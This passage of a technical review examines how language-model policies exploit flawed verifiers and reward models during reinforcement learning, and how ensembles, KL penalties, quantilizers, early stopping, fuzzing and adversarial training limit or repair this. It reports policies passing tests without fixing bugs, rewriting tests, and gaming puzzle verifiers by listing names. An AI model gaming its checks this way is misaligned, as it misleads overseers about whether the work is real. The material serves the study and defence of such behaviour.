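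To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose a checker rejects 600 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 60 of those and finds 10 correct. About 100 of the 600 should then be correct. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, the false negative rate is 100/500, or 20%. But if 200 of the accepted answers are exploits, the true rate is 100/300, or 33%. The rechecks would miss these exploits because they cover only rejected answers.

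### What the corrections gained

Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the policy scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction without the division. Heavy random noise had lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 27.4 points, and the correction raised it from 24.9% to 31.6%, recovering only about a quarter of the loss. With the correction under lighter noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, higher than its 65.7% with clean rewards. They suggest that the correction may also act as regularization. Since it only rescales the rewards, the result could also mean that the original learning rate or KL penalty suited Llama-3.2-1B badly.

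They then used real reward models and estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training problems. They made wrong answers for the estimate by altering the numbers in half of the correct ones. The correction gained 2.3 to 6.7 points on grade-school mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming. But an altered answer may be easier to reject than a mistake the policy makes itself, which would make the estimated false positive rate too low.

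The smaller gains may also be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues ran a version of the backward correction that kept GRPO's usual division. Their proof implies that this version should have no effect, but it scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected training with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. Unless those runs differed in some other way, differences of 2 or 3 points between single runs are weak evidence.

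Both methods assume random errors, and nobody has tested either against an exploitable false positive. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes.

*CleanRM* (2026) relaxes the assumption of random errors by allowing error rates to differ between examples. It applies a similar correction to the training of a reward model, using a few clean labels. Its guarantee holds only if the estimated rates are right. Even with perfect estimates, this type of correction fails against a trigger that always works. Among outputs that contain the trigger, the verifier passes correct and wrong ones alike, so its marks contain no information about which are correct. J is then 0, and the formula divides by zero.

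### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, assuming that when one model scores a bad output too highly, the others seldom will. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. A worst-case ensemble uses the lowest score, and an uncertainty-penalised ensemble subtracts a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the scores.

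| Answer | Scores from four models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 6, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bad answer that fools all four | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In this example, the mean still ranks the answer that fools one model above the sound answer, while the two cautious methods reverse that order. All three methods give the top rank to the answer that fools every model.

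The scores also need a common zero. A reward model trained on human preferences learns only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so one model might score every answer 3 points higher than another. The lowest score would then usually come from the same model and reveal little about disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small penalty during training to keep the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

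Earlier in 2023, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger studied all three methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones, and concluded that ensembles are effective against reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed. For each task, they then turned each model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles.

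On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. They also disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them.

The researchers compared two types of ensemble, each with five members. In one, the members shared the same pretraining, and in the other, each member had its own. When the largest reward models chose the best of several Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy this often:

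| Scorer | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

How the members' scores were combined mattered less. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the worst-case score generally did worse. Variety among the members therefore seems to have helped more than cautious scoring.

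These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which could share the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, as a judge. Its judgments also favored ensembles, but showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did.

### Errors that every member shares

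Even the ensembles with separate pretraining failed when their members all liked the same bad feature. Eisenstein and colleagues found several examples after reinforcement learning:

- The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied much more of the original post.
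- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The lists are especially informative because people had shown no clear preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to outputs unlike the training data, where all the reward models made the same error. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but disagree too little about unfamiliar ones. A penalty for disagreement is then close to zero on the outputs where it is most needed.

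Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need but has not solved this problem. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) instead build one reward model with eight internal parts, called experts, and merge them after training. The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

Fu and Xue trained a small policy, TinyLlama-1.1B, against their merged model, against WARM, and against four-member ensembles using each of the three combining methods. They measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model. Their best versions generally got higher gold scores than the alternatives, but these scores still peaked and then fell. When they gave too little weight to the expert that handles every input, the training reward kept rising while the gold score fell.

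The comparison has two weaknesses. The ensemble members differed only in their random seeds, and Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that ensembles need separately pretrained members to do well. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models under test, so it may have missed errors they all shared.

Researchers have also tried combining language-model judges in ways that account for their correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite two such studies. In the one that found nine judges to be worth about two independent votes, better combining methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and nine independent judges. The other did better and stopped two known trigger phrases from working. Neither study used the combined judges to train a policy.

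An ensemble therefore helps to the extent that its members' errors are independent. Disagreement among the members suggests that a score is uncertain, but members that share an error can agree on a wrong score. Adding one scorer built on different data or with a different method will usually help more than adding several copies trained with new random seeds.

Disagreement can also show where better labels would be most useful. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained on their own majority answers, with correct labels supplied for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

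## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

A developer who can't fix the reward can restrain the policy instead. The common ways to do this are a KL penalty, early stopping, pessimism about unfamiliar outputs, and quantilization. Garrabrant listed such restraint as a remedy for extremal error because it keeps the policy near familiar outputs, where the proxy reward is most reliable.

When the reward error is ordinary noise, optimising less hard mostly lowers the true reward. In the best-of-100 example with noise alone, a random pick from the top half of the batch would have a true reward of about 0.56, compared with 1.77 for the top answer. The exceptions are noise with occasional enormous errors and noise that is largest for bad answers.

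### The rise and fall of true reward

Most of these methods measure how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the reference model. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own outputs and measured in nats. Best-of-N selection has a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 nats when N is 100.

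In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward in their experiments changed with this distance. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before the true reward fell.

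Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the reference model, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same true reward, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference model than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

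The same curve appears when developers train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these policies' win rates well.

More recent work connects the safe distance to the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an idealised case in which the true values of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

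σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and may only exploit the reward model's mistakes. Data buys distance slowly, because a hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats.

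Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, and the trend held when noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. Random label noise therefore didn't require a different rule, although they suspect that it takes more data for the noise to average out. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

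### What a KL penalty does to an exploit

With a KL penalty of strength β, training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the standard solution. In the notation used here, the best policy gives output y to prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

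where π₀ is the reference model, r is the proxy reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At this optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another changes the reward and the penalty by equal amounts, so nothing is left to gain.

An accept-or-reject verifier gives every accepted output a reward of 1, so the formula weights them all by the same factor, exp(1/β). At each prompt, the ratio of exploits to correct outputs therefore stays the same as in the reference model, however strong the penalty is.

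The table applies the formula to two problems. The reference model produces the exploit 1% of the time on both, but it solves the easy problem 20% of the time and the hard one 0.1% of the time.

| Penalty β | Easy: correct | Easy: exploit | Hard: correct | Hard: exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 63.1% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
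| 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 90.5% |

On the easy problem, correct outputs outnumber exploits 20 to 1 in every row, which keeps exploits from taking over even when the penalty is weak. On the hard problem, exploits outnumber correct outputs 10 to 1 in every row, and they make up almost all of the policy's outputs when the penalty is weak. If the training set has equal numbers of both problems, correct outputs outnumber exploits about 10 to 1 overall in the reference model, but the two are almost equally common at β = 0.1.

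The ratio of exploits to good answers does change when the reward is a graded score and exploits score higher than honest work. If an exploit scores 10 and a good answer scores 2, training with a KL penalty of β = 2 multiplies the original ratio by e⁴, or about 55. With β = 1, the original ratio is multiplied by almost 3,000. Training can drift away from the optimum, so the formula shows what a KL penalty could achieve under ideal conditions.

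### Light and heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws such as 1/x² are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

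The proof starts with the reference model and a high threshold t. Suppose a new policy raises the probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Because each of these outputs has a reward above t, they raise the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were under the reference model. The table shows the KL divergence when the new policy raises the average reward by at least 10.

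| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence if the tail is 1/x² | KL divergence if the tail is e^(−x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the reference model approaches zero as the threshold rises. If those huge rewards are errors, the policy has a much higher proxy reward but is almost identical to the reference model, so its true reward has hardly changed. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because there is almost no divergence to penalise. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats.

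Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value at the optimum grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may not find them. The result also requires rewards that can be arbitrarily large. An accept-or-reject verifier avoids the problem because no output can earn more than 1, although the policy can still exploit the verifier's errors. Capping a graded reward also works, but it can distort the goal. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore the size of very large gains and losses.

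To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is good evidence about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

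### Errors that depend on the true value

If real reward models have light tails, it's puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of the true value. In their example, the proxy is right on average for outputs of every quality, but it has random errors only for mediocre outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting harder can't raise the average true value much above 1.

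*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the theory to dependent errors. When the true value and the error are jointly normal, and the true value varies more than the error, harder selection always raises the true value, whatever the correlation between them. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average true value of outputs that score above a high threshold m is about

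m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m when c is 0 and 0.62m when c is 0.3. A linear dependence like this can't make the true reward rise and then fall.

In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the average true value instead falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, as selection gets harder. The true value averages 1 before selection, and the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outputs. The average falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1 and only outputs scoring above 100 survive, the average true value is about 0.0001 when the chance of an error above x is 1/x², but about 0.000001 when the chance is 1/x³. This is because, with the lighter tail, an error that large is even stronger evidence that the output is bad. The tail's heaviness alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much harm selection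 will do.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough rule for how narrowly to select outputs when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true value, a developer should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outputs. At a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

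This would be far too cautious for normal noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own formula for that case suggests a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until selection reaches about the top 2 in 100 billion. The true value keeps rising even after that.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a reference model by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising a reward that leaves out something people care about. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor's main guarantee is that the expected harm from using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from using the reference model. That limit is 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%.

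A quantilizer never makes any output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference model does. If harm is measured on a scale that never goes below zero, the average harm can't grow by more than that factor either. This guarantee holds even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected reward.

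In the earlier example, the scorer gives a 10 to exploits worth −1, and exploits make up 1% of ordinary outputs. All the exploits rank at the top, so a 10% quantilizer picks an exploit 10% of the time, and a 1% quantilizer picks one every time.

| Top fraction q | Exploits among chosen answers | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.05 |
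| 5% | 20% | 1.02 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 100% | −1.00 |

The best q is about 7%, which gives a true value of 1.06, compared with about 0.92 for best-of-N at its best batch size. But if noise were the only error, moving from q = 1% to q = 10% would reduce the true value from 1.88 to 1.24. A developer who doesn't know how common the exploit is can't tell which situation they are in.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer. A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, but another policy with the same KL divergence could produce the exploit up to 64% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence is an average and does not limit how much more likely any single output can become.

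Best-of-N does limit this, because it makes no output more than N times as likely. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a 10% quantilizer. It is also easy to run, and a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as a simple method that is almost as good as a quantilizer. Training a policy to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

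Quantilizers also have trouble with repeated decisions. An agent that uses q = 10% for three decisions in a row can make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. The guarantee is also weak if the reference model often behaves badly, since at q = 10% it only limits expected harm to ten times that model's.

### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping needs a way to tell when the true reward is about to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from a geometric picture of training. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then slides it along that side. Sliding can reduce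 the true reward, even if the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

The early-stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the greatest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. Beyond that point, further training would start to lower at least one possible true reward within the limit.

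The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and decision trees. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It's therefore a poor choice unless a fall would be very harmful. The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer's estimate of θ is too low.

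This rule is pessimistic because it protects against the worst true reward the developer considers possible. Other pessimistic methods lower the scores of outputs for which the reward model has little data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary reward estimate can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant outputs. Lowering scores where data are scarce won't catch an exploit that was common in the reward model's training data and that labellers consistently overrated, because the model has plenty of data on it.

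Khalaf and colleagues measure the true reward more directly, on a sample. They consider selection methods with adjustable strength, including soft best-of-N, which picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. For best-of-N and several related methods, they prove that as selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is only one peak to find.

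The HedgeTune algorithm finds that turning point from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-N, it looks for the λ at which the proxy and true scores of the selected answers are uncorrelated. In one test, the proxy was accurate except for the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With batches of about 50 or more, hedging raised the true reward by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune also found the turning point for small reward models trained on preferences with 25% of the labels flipped.

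Calibrating this setting mainly requires true scores for a sample of answers. A developer who has these should also read the answers with the highest rewards but low true scores, since they may reveal the exploit. The setting applies only to the policy that produced the sample, so the developer needs to recalibrate it after further training.

### Measuring distance for agents

An agent takes many actions in sequence, so small changes in its behaviour can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of people with diabetes. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less insulin each time. Each action stayed close to what the original policy would have done, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

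They proposed penalising differences in how often the policy reaches each state, as well as in the actions it takes there. They also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises large changes more heavily. If a policy makes an outcome 100 times as likely, that outcome contributes log 100, or 4.6, to the average that defines KL divergence, but 99 to the one that defines chi-squared divergence.

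If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the original policy, their method comes with a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and the gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain must be at least 0.63. If the divergence is 4, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.14.

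The table shows the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

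The KL penalty on actions prevented disaster in every test, but in the pandemic and glucose tests it brought no real improvement on the original policy. Penalising the states as well made a large difference for glucose. The chatbot gives a single response, so measuring distance by actions alone is equivalent to including states, and the small difference in its results comes from using chi-squared instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two measures to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

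These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring distance by states doesn't fix the heavy-tailed problem if the penalty is still a KL divergence.

### Restraint as a stopgap

When a developer suspects an exploit but hasn't found its trigger, limiting optimisation is a sound stopgap if the exploit is rare in the reference model, honest answers are much more common on the same problems, and the exploit gets no more reward than an honest answer. Under these conditions, a KL penalty keeps exploits a small minority of accepted outputs, at least near the optimum.

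Best-of-N and quantilizers limit how often exploits appear, however much reward an exploit gets. If an audit of 300 outputs from the reference model finds no exploits, their rate is probably below 1%, so best-of-10 should produce them less than about 10% of the time. The audit would miss any exploit that the auditors can't recognise, and 10% is too high if a single exploit could do serious damage.

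Limiting optimisation slows an exploit but doesn't stop it if the exploit gets more reward than a genuine solution, or if it appears on problems the policy can rarely solve. In both cases, the exploit's share of the policy's outputs grows each time the penalty is loosened. Replacing the reference model with the current policy also increases that share. Ten rounds of training with β = 1, each using the previous round's optimum as its reference model, produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. On the hard problem above, this raises the exploit's share from 1% to 90.5%.

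Early stopping can preserve a good policy, but the exploit still earns reward if training resumes. Stopping Wu and Tang's runs at step 20 would have kept the models from going back to rewriting the tests, but at that point they had only limited success at the task.

Even when limiting optimisation works, it gives up a lot of true value. The best quantilizer in the example above reaches a true value of 1.06, while removing the flaw and choosing the best of 100 answers gives 1.77.

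## Remedies for exploits: patching the reward and adversarial training

A developer who finds an exploit can repair the reward instead of restraining the policy. A full repair has five steps: find the flaw, fix it, check that correct work still passes, undo what the policy learned from the flaw, and search for flaws again.

### Searching for flaws before training

Finding a flaw takes the least work before a policy has learned to exploit it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for flaws by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. The fuzzer starts from a task with a known answer, generates many types of wrong answer, and records which ones the verifier accepts. A stricter verifier grades the same answers, and each disagreement between the two verifiers points to a possible flaw.

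Ray tested three verifiers that contained deliberate bugs. The verifier for mathematics accepted 83% of the wrong answers, the one for programs accepted 56%, and the one for tool calls (structured requests that a model writes to use other software) accepted 87%. Ray then added checks one at a time. The table shows the results for tool calls.

| Check added | Wrong tool calls still accepted |
| --- | --- |
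| Required fields are present (original verifier) | 87.4% |
| Tool name is right | 74.8% |
| Values in the fields are right | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Nothing surrounds the tool call | 0% |

Checking the values helped most, although each drop depends partly on how many wrong calls of that type the fuzzer produced. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%.

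Ray planted the bugs and also wrote the fixes, so a rate of 0% means only that the fixes cover the types of error the fuzzer generates. Fuzzing also showed that Math-Verify, an existing program, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 accepted answers mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on how strictly the task requires a marked answer.

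Another existing checker rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing set therefore needs correct outputs too, because without them a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### An audit of programming tasks

Fuzzing with fixed types of error works less well for long programs, which can be wrong in too many ways. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used language models as attackers instead. The main test covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. For each task, the attacker tried to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any input.

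| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs the bug report describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch that differs from the reference fix only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

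Comparing the patches with the reference fix showed that 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing "exploits" were the fix itself when the model had not seen it. An earlier version of the audit, which Gupta and Joshi cite, put the share of hackable tasks at about 28.5% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered it to 22.4% after finding that three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks passed only with the real fix. In R2E-Gym, which was made for training, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable.

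Policies exploit such tasks much less often than a determined attacker can. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, an attacker made two attempts at each of 112 tasks, one of them after seeing the tests, and produced exploits for 9. But Rajan's check of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models confirmed only 12 as wrong. The rate was higher in data used to train an open coding model, where 60 of 873 passing patches that differed from the reference fix were wrong. Language models made these judgements, and no person checked them.

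### Checking that correct work still passes

Language models can easily write extra tests to strengthen a weak test suite, but those tests can reject correct fixes. Rajan asked Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the known exploits, then ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Some of these tried to load code from the wrong place or called a function incorrectly.

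If a developer adds such a test, neither the exploit nor correct work earns reward. This replaces an exploitable false positive with a systematic false negative, and if every attempt fails, the policy learns nothing from the task. At this defect rate, adding one unchecked test to each of 22 hackable tasks would leave about 14 tasks that reject the reference fix. A faulty test can also reward the wrong behaviour. One required the opposite of what the function's documentation described, so only a wrong program could pass it.

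Asking another language model to approve the tests did not solve the problem. In one run, the judge model reported that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The audit's first version had reported repairing 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60. Running the tests later showed that it had repaired only 2 of the 8 tasks that were actually hackable, partly because a software error had given the test writer the wrong exploits.

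A better rule is to keep a test only if the reference fix passes it and the exploit fails it when both are run. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data. A test that meets the rule may still reject a valid alternative to the reference fix, so a developer should also run it on other solutions known to be correct.

Careful manual repair also leaves flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits for 23.

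### Using the structure of the task

Sometimes a developer can close a loophole without anticipating each exploit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains and must find a rule for which ones go east. A correct rule might be that trains with a red car go east. The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

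The researchers fixed this by renaming the trains and cars and testing the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. Unlike most of the tests in Rajan's audit, this check can't reject a correct rule, because correct rules never depend on the names.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model were trained for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier as the reward and the other with the renaming check. With the original verifier, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles began to open around step 250 and reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

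Helff and colleagues also ran the check on other developers' models. On 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano passed the original check but failed the renamed one. None of the models they believed were trained without RLVR did this on any puzzle.

The evidence comes from one type of puzzle and one pair of training runs. The check also closes only one loophole. A rule that identified each eastbound train by its full description instead of its name would still pass after the renaming, even though it would be no more general than the list.

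### Which flaw to patch first

An audit may find more flaws than a developer can fix at once. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) argue in *Wrong the Same Way* that a flaw is more dangerous if it lets the same mistake pass on many tasks, so ranking flaws by how many wrong outputs each lets through can be misleading.

A policy uses the same parameters for every task, so a reward on one task can make a habit more likely on all of them. Suppose a policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every task, and the verifier accepts that answer on a fraction u of tasks. If the policy passes a fraction V of attempts on each task, the wrong answer scores 1 − V above average where the verifier accepts it and V below average where the verifier rejects it. Averaged over all tasks, its advantage is

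u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V.

A trick that works on 60% of tasks therefore tends to spread until the policy passes 60% of its attempts, then fade. A trick that works on 1% of tasks should fade almost from the start. If the policy uses the trick mainly where it works, rejections discourage the trick less, and it can spread even if u is small. Li and colleagues derive a more general version of this result, but warn that other effects in training can be about as large.

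One test of the idea used a very small model that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed the same. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5% and the model reached 97.4% accuracy. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% and accuracy was 84.0%, though the ten runs varied widely. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the difference, which is good evidence that shared parameters caused it.

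To compare patches, Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and other wrong answers on a single problem each. One patch removed the error that worked on every problem, and the other removed the same number of single-problem errors. At a low learning rate, the first patch led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%. At a learning rate three times as high, the first patch was ahead by 38 points, give or take 9. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 out of 1 in every case, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

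Shared parameters caused only part of the gap. In a version where problems shared no parameters, the patches still differed by 6 points because the model had started out making one kind of mistake more often than the other. This initial difference could account for most of the 8-point gap but little of the 38-point one.

These results also show a drawback of the KL penalty. Training normally suppressed the wrong answers that worked on only one problem, but a penalty of β = 0.3 kept them at their original share, as the formula in the previous section predicts, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

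The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted its mistakes, so the effect in a large model could be quite different from 38 points. But the ranking rule is easy to apply. For each flaw, a developer can check how many tasks the same trick works on and how often the current policy uses it. For example, a flaw that lets the policy overwrite the tests in every programming task should be fixed before a missing test in one of them.

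### Adversarial training of reward models and judges

Adversarial training uses examples to change a neural network's behaviour, since a developer can't patch the network by adding a line of code. The developer searches for wrong outputs that the reward model or judge scores highly, labels them as wrong, and trains it on them alongside ordinary examples. The developer can then repeat the search against the new version.

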